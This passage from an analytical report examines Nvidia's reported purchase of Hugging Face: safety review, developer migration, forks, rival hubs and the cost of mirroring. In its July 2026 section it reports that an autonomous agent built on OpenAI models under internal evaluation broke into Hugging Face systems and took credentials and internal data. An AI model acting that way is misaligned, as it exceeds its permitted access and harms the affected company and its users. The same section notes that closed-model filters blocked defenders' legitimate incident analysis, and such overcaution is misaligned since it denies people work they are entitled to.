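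A delay would keep researchers waiting, small developers might struggle to answer the reviewers' questions, and a maker who disliked the results could publish elsewhere. The reviewers could also favour some companies. If Nvidia held up a Chinese model for two weeks and released its own Nemotron the same day, outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the reason.

### The July 2026 intrusion

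The Hub's own security matters as much as the safety of individual models. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its published software was clean. It reported the incident to the police.

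Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI had been evaluating the models internally and called the incident "unprecedented". Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

The damage could have been much worse if an intruder had replaced a popular model with an altered one. Programs fetched all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the Hub's most downloaded model, about 7 million times a day in the first seven months of 2026. A developer can set a program to accept only one exact version, which protects against later changes, but many programs fetch the latest.

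The response also gave supporters of Chinese models a good example. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the filters on the closed models they tried couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Staff instead ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive records in-house. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

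OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, but a small company under attack may not get the same access in time. But a good American open model would help that company just as much as a Chinese one, so the episode is a better argument against restricting open models in general than against the chairmen's recommendations.

### Whether Nvidia would be more careful

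Nvidia could afford to make the Hub safer. At $200,000 each, the 90 reviewers would cost about $18 million a year, which Nvidia earns in less than an hour. It could also lend GPUs for automatic tests and hire more people to watch for intruders. In his announcement, Huang mentioned safety and model evaluation but gave no budget or list of tests.

Huang tends to discuss safety as a benefit of open models. "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity," he said in a statement quoted in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Raises Bet on Open-Source AI With $13B Hugging Face Deal*. According to Webull, Nvidia also launched an AI safety consortium with Microsoft and other companies in the summer of 2026 to explore how open models could help with cybersecurity. The July intrusion supports his argument. But a model that helps defenders may also help attackers, and neither the statement nor the consortium's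 stated aim covers when a company should hold a model back.

The main worry is that Nvidia profits from wide use of models. Gating a model or delaying it by two weeks means fewer downloads, and probably fewer people renting GPUs in the weeks when interest is highest. Nvidia also signed the July open letter against premature restrictions on open models. A safety team that wanted to delay a popular model would have to persuade a company with commercial and political reasons to release it.

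However, independence didn't make Hugging Face especially careful. It wanted growth too, and it left deepfake models online after journalists sent it the links. Nvidia may well moderate tools that digitally undress people better than Hugging Face has, because it would have more money to do so, a more valuable reputation to protect, and almost nothing to lose by removing them.

A powerful general model would be a harder test. Suppose a laboratory wants to publish one that is excellent at programming and unusually good at breaking into computers. Thousands of businesses would want to run it, many of them on new Nvidia GPUs, and the laboratory might be one of Nvidia's customers. An independent Hugging Face would have had some reason to publish it quickly, but Nvidia would have far more money at stake.

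## Whether developers could move elsewhere

Developers who disliked how Nvidia ran the Hub could move their models and programs to another site. The possibility that they would leave is the main check on Nvidia that doesn't need a regulator. This check is fairly strong for popular models, which are easy to copy, but weaker for the links, accounts and habits built around them, which are harder to move.

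### Code and weights that anyone may copy

Hugging Face publishes transformers, datasets and tokenizers under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone continue the code and is about as permissive as llama.cpp's MIT licence. Nvidia could put future versions under stricter terms, but it couldn't withdraw those already released. The Apache licence doesn't cover the owner's trademarks, so a separate continuation of the code, known as a fork, would need a new name.

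Forks sometimes succeed. In January 2010 Oracle bought Sun Microsystems, which owned the free office software OpenOffice. That September many of the main contributors left and continued developing the code as LibreOffice. The major Linux distributions switched to LibreOffice, and Oracle gave up OpenOffice in 2011.

A fork of transformers would be harder to staff, because the people best able to lead it are the ones Nvidia would be paying to stay. But AMD and Amazon could maintain a fork alongside the original, paying a few engineers to add better support for their chips to each new Hugging Face release for as long as the licence allowed it.

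The right to copy weights depends on each model's licence. The software company MoClaw found permissive licences on 71.5% of the top 1,000 models. Other licences add conditions. GLM-5.3's licence, for example, is close to the MIT licence except for a clause that applies above $10 billion, according to noze. Models without any licence are the hardest to include in a mirror (a copy of the Hub on someone else's machines), because nobody has clear permission to republish them.

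### What breaks when a team leaves

Suppose a translation company's program loads its model with this line:

`AutoModel.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B")`

The library looks for the model on huggingface.co by default, even though the line of code doesn't include Hugging Face's name. The program then downloads the files and keeps a copy on the machine. If the company lost access to the Hub, machines that already had the copy could keep working, but a new server would stop with an error.

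The company can fix this by changing the HF_ENDPOINT setting to the address of a mirror. Many developers in China already do this to reach the Hub's files through HF-Mirror, which describes itself as a public-interest project. But the mirror has to answer requests in the same format as the Hub and hold the model under the same name. *Supported models and datasets*, a list for users of a ModelScope training tool, gives identical names for Qwen models on ModelScope and the Hub. But Meta's Llama 3 is under "meta-llama" on the Hub and "LLM-Research" on ModelScope, so a program that requested the Hub's name from ModelScope would fail.

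Other problems would appear over the following days. A program that accepts only one exact version of the model identifies that version by a code from the repository's history, so the mirror must have copied the history too. The company's access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and its webhooks, which alert other software when a repository changes, would be useless on another site. If someone had copied only the weights, the company would lack the model card, which often has the instructions and settings for running the model well. noze points out that these can take longer to work out than anything else.

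One team could perhaps do all this in a few days. noze advises companies to prepare by keeping local copies of the models they depend on, recording the exact versions and checking that the files haven't changed.

Moving is harder for a model's publisher, because deleting the original would break other people's programs that download it. Hugging Face forwards requests when a repository is renamed within the Hub, but it would have little reason to forward them to a competitor. So publishers who want to leave will probably keep their old repositories and add copies elsewhere.

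If a model's developer moved its files to another site, the compressed and adapted versions made by other developers would stay on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads, according to The AI Wire. If Alibaba moved all its own files, thousands of other people would have to move theirs before laptop users had the same choice of versions on the new site.

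Anyone can copy the public information around a model. A dataset called *model cards with metadata* collects the cards, likes and download counts in bulk. But the copied counts stop rising, and discussions are hard to continue because the people in them have no accounts on the new site. Links also keep pointing to the old address. noze found 58 links to huggingface.co in its own archive, spread across 18 articles, all of them explaining how to get and run a model.

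### Rival hubs

Several sites could take some of the Hub's users, but most belong to companies with conflicts of their own.

| Alternative | Owner and funding | Size | Who can add models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Alibaba | 170,000 models, 25 million users | Any user |
| Gitee | OSChina, with 2025 revenue of about $34 million | More than 14 million developers, mostly sharing code | Any user |
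| GitHub | Microsoft | More than 180 million developers, mostly sharing code | Any user, within tight file limits |
| Kaggle | Google | More than 20 million users, many there for competitions | Any user |
| Ollama's library | A startup with venture funding | A few hundred model families | The company picks the main list, and users can add their own |
| Cloud catalogues | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | More than 10,000 of the Hub's models at Microsoft | The cloud company |
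| Torrent sites | Volunteers | No reliable count | Anyone who keeps a computer online |

Only ModelScope comes close to doing the same job as the Hub. It grew from 70,000 models in June 2025 to 170,000 in March 2026, according to *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. That is about 6% of the number on the Hub, although ModelScope reports more users.

ModelScope's smaller number of models wouldn't by itself stop it from replacing the Hub for most purposes. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of the Hub's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 models, and ModelScope hosts nearly four times as many, though not necessarily the ones that developers download most from the Hub.

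ModelScope's founder, Zhou Jingren, told 李 (2025), in *魔搭社区2周年*, that the site had been "open, neutral and non-profit" from the start. Alibaba's competitors, such as Tencent and DeepSeek, publish there, as do Google and Nvidia. But Alibaba makes the Qwen models, designs AI chips and runs a large cloud business, so a developer who left the Hub over Nvidia's conflict of interest would find a similar one at ModelScope. Local governments also support the site. For example, Nanjing announced closer cooperation with Alibaba at a ModelScope conference (CCPIT Nanjing, *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference*, 2026). An American bank or defence supplier would probably find it hard to justify relying on ModelScope.

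Even Chinese laboratories don't treat ModelScope as a substitute for Hugging Face. 观察者网 reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on both sites, and that China's weather service chose GitHub, Hugging Face and ModelScope for its forecasting model. The article concludes that China has its own hub but lacks the one developers elsewhere use by default.

Most downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models appear to come from Hugging Face, even though Alibaba owns the main alternative. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, reports about 2.05 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 and just over 3 billion from all sites since the models first came out. If the two counts are comparable, Hugging Face accounts for at least two-thirds of all Qwen downloads.

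OSChina, which runs the code-sharing site Gitee, has a better claim to independence. In 2023 it raised 775 million yuan and used the money to buy back control from the search company Baidu, whose stake fell from 51.54% to 14.04%. OSChina told 钛媒体 that it made a profit of about 22 million yuan in 2025 and is preparing to list its shares (*英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*). It argues that Nvidia's purchase makes the need for an independent Chinese hub more urgent, an argument that also helps it appeal to investors. Its AI platform is much newer than its code business, and it has little following outside China.

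GitHub has the most developers, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count of more than 5 million AI-related projects there in late 2025. But these are mostly code. GitHub rejects ordinary files above 100 megabytes, and its service for large files limits each one to a few gigabytes, so developers would have to split a big model into hundreds of pieces to upload it.

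### The cost of a mirror

Copying everything on the Hub would be very expensive. Chaumond (2026), one of the founders, wrote on June 2 that the Hub's total storage had doubled in five months and at that rate would pass one exabyte (a million terabytes) by the end of the year. This implies roughly 380,000 terabytes in June. The total presumably includes private files, which an outsider couldn't copy, so one exabyte is a high estimate for a full public mirror at the end of 2026.

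A simple copy of the Hub could need more storage than the Hub itself. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains that the Hub splits files into chunks and stores identical chunks only once. When someone changes part of a model, the Hub saves only the new chunks, whereas a mirror without such a system would save the whole file again. In an advertised example, the system reduces the storage needed from 66 terabytes to 41.

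Most users would need far less than a full mirror. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) focus on about 1,500 main language models that they consider the foundation of open AI. The table compares a mirror of those models with a mirror of the 44,000 most-used models and a full mirror. It assumes 16 bits per parameter throughout and an average of 100 billion parameters for the 1,500 models. For the 44,000, it uses 20.8 billion, Hugging Face's average for models downloaded in 2025.

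| What the mirror holds | Size in terabytes | Yearly storage at $8 per terabyte a month | Yearly storage at $23 per terabyte a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 main language models | 300 | $29,000 | $83,000 |
| 44,000 most-used models | 1,830 | $176,000 | $505,000 |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | $96 million | $276 million |

The lower price is the cheapest rate for public files in Hugging Face's Storage Buckets, and the higher one is Amazon's list price. The middle estimate leaves out datasets, and it could easily be several times too low because many repositories hold the same model in several formats. Even at five times the estimated size, storing the models behind nearly all downloads would cost at most about $2.5 million a year, which a university consortium or a foundation could afford.

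Traffic is harder to estimate because Hugging Face doesn't seem to publish a total. If each of the 11,800 early downloads of Tencent's Hy3 had fetched all 598 gigabytes, the total for that model would have been about 7,000 terabytes. Amazon charges roughly $50 per terabyte for very large volumes, so serving this one model would have cost about $350,000 in a few weeks. The true figure is lower, since a download can be counted even when the weights aren't fetched. A mirror could reduce this cost by using a storage company that doesn't charge for traffic, such as Cloudflare, or by sharing the load among volunteers.

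Nvidia could make a full copy of the Hub difficult even without deleting anything. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, an exabyte takes about two and a half years to download. The 44,000 most-used models would take less than two days at that speed, but the Hub limits how fast ordinary users can make requests, and Nvidia could tighten those limits.

The companies that could easily pay for a full mirror, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all sell their own chips or cloud services. A neutral body could probably afford to mirror only the popular part of the site. That would protect most users but leave out nearly 3 million models that few people download, including some for languages with few speakers and narrow research subjects.

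Any rival would also have to match Hugging Face's prices. Most users pay nothing, and Hugging Face's *Storage limits* sets no maximum size for a single model or dataset, although uploads count towards the account's total allowance. Hugging Face's *Private storage, at the best price* compares the company's storage for businesses with Amazon's. A customer that stores 250 terabytes and sends out 100 terabytes a month would save $118,092 a year, or 74%, with Hugging Face, so moving to Amazon at list price would nearly quadruple the bill.

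Some large publishers have recently become more dependent on the Hub. On August 5, 2026, three weeks before The Information reported the sale to Nvidia, the American research institute Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage to nearly 2,000 terabytes and exempting the institute from the usual request limits. By the estimate above, that is enough space for the 44,000 most-used models. Ai2 would struggle to find the same offer elsewhere.

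### What has happened since August 2026

Very little migration is visible so far. No major model maker appears to have left the Hub or announced that it will, and no fork of transformers or llama.cpp seems to have attracted a significant following. No government or foundation appears to have announced a full public mirror.

A few small projects have tried to attract worried users. The storage company Hippius promoted its own model registry in *Hugging Face Alternatives* before Nvidia had confirmed the purchase. In *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face*, NitrAI wrote that open AI can't depend on companies' goodwill, and invited people to look at a registry that shares models by BitTorrent. With BitTorrent, people who have a file send pieces of it to those who want it, so nobody has to pay for one large server. But the registry was in an early test stage and still looking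 for people to share the files. None of these projects seems to have reported how many models or users moved.

A file shared by torrent disappears if everybody stops sharing it, and a torrent can't easily enforce a maker's conditions for access. llama.garden, which predates the deal, avoids the first problem by starting downloads from Hugging Face's servers, according to Daily News' *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution*. This makes llama.garden faster and more reliable today, but it would be much less useful if Nvidia cut off access to those servers.

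Some interest in backups is unrelated to Nvidia. In June 2026, users of Nvidia's developer forum were already discussing how to prepare for government restrictions on the Hub. One user in the thread, *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, warned that model makers also withdraw their own models, citing two from Microsoft.

Developers have kept using the Hub. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists new models on Hugging Face dated September 4 and 5, just after the announcement. One of them, GLM-5.3, had 410,100 downloads within days. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, has since become the most-liked model on Hugging Face. It got more than 13,000 likes in its first month and had nearly 19,000 by December 5, according to *阿里巴巴開源AI模型奪冠* (葉, 2026).

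This is weak evidence that users would tolerate worse treatment, because Nvidia doesn't own the Hub yet and hasn't been able to change anything. Developers who left now would go through a full move to avoid a problem that may never arise. In the discussion under NitrAI's post, one developer said their models were too large to host elsewhere at a reasonable price, but added, "If a rival crops up I'll dual-host most likely."

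If enough publishers did that, the threat of leaving would become much more credible, because users could switch without waiting for anyone to copy the files. A small number would be enough, since 50 publishers account for about 80% of the Hub's downloads. But Sentence Transformers, which publishes the Hub's most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is unlikely to go first because it has been part of Hugging Face since 2025.
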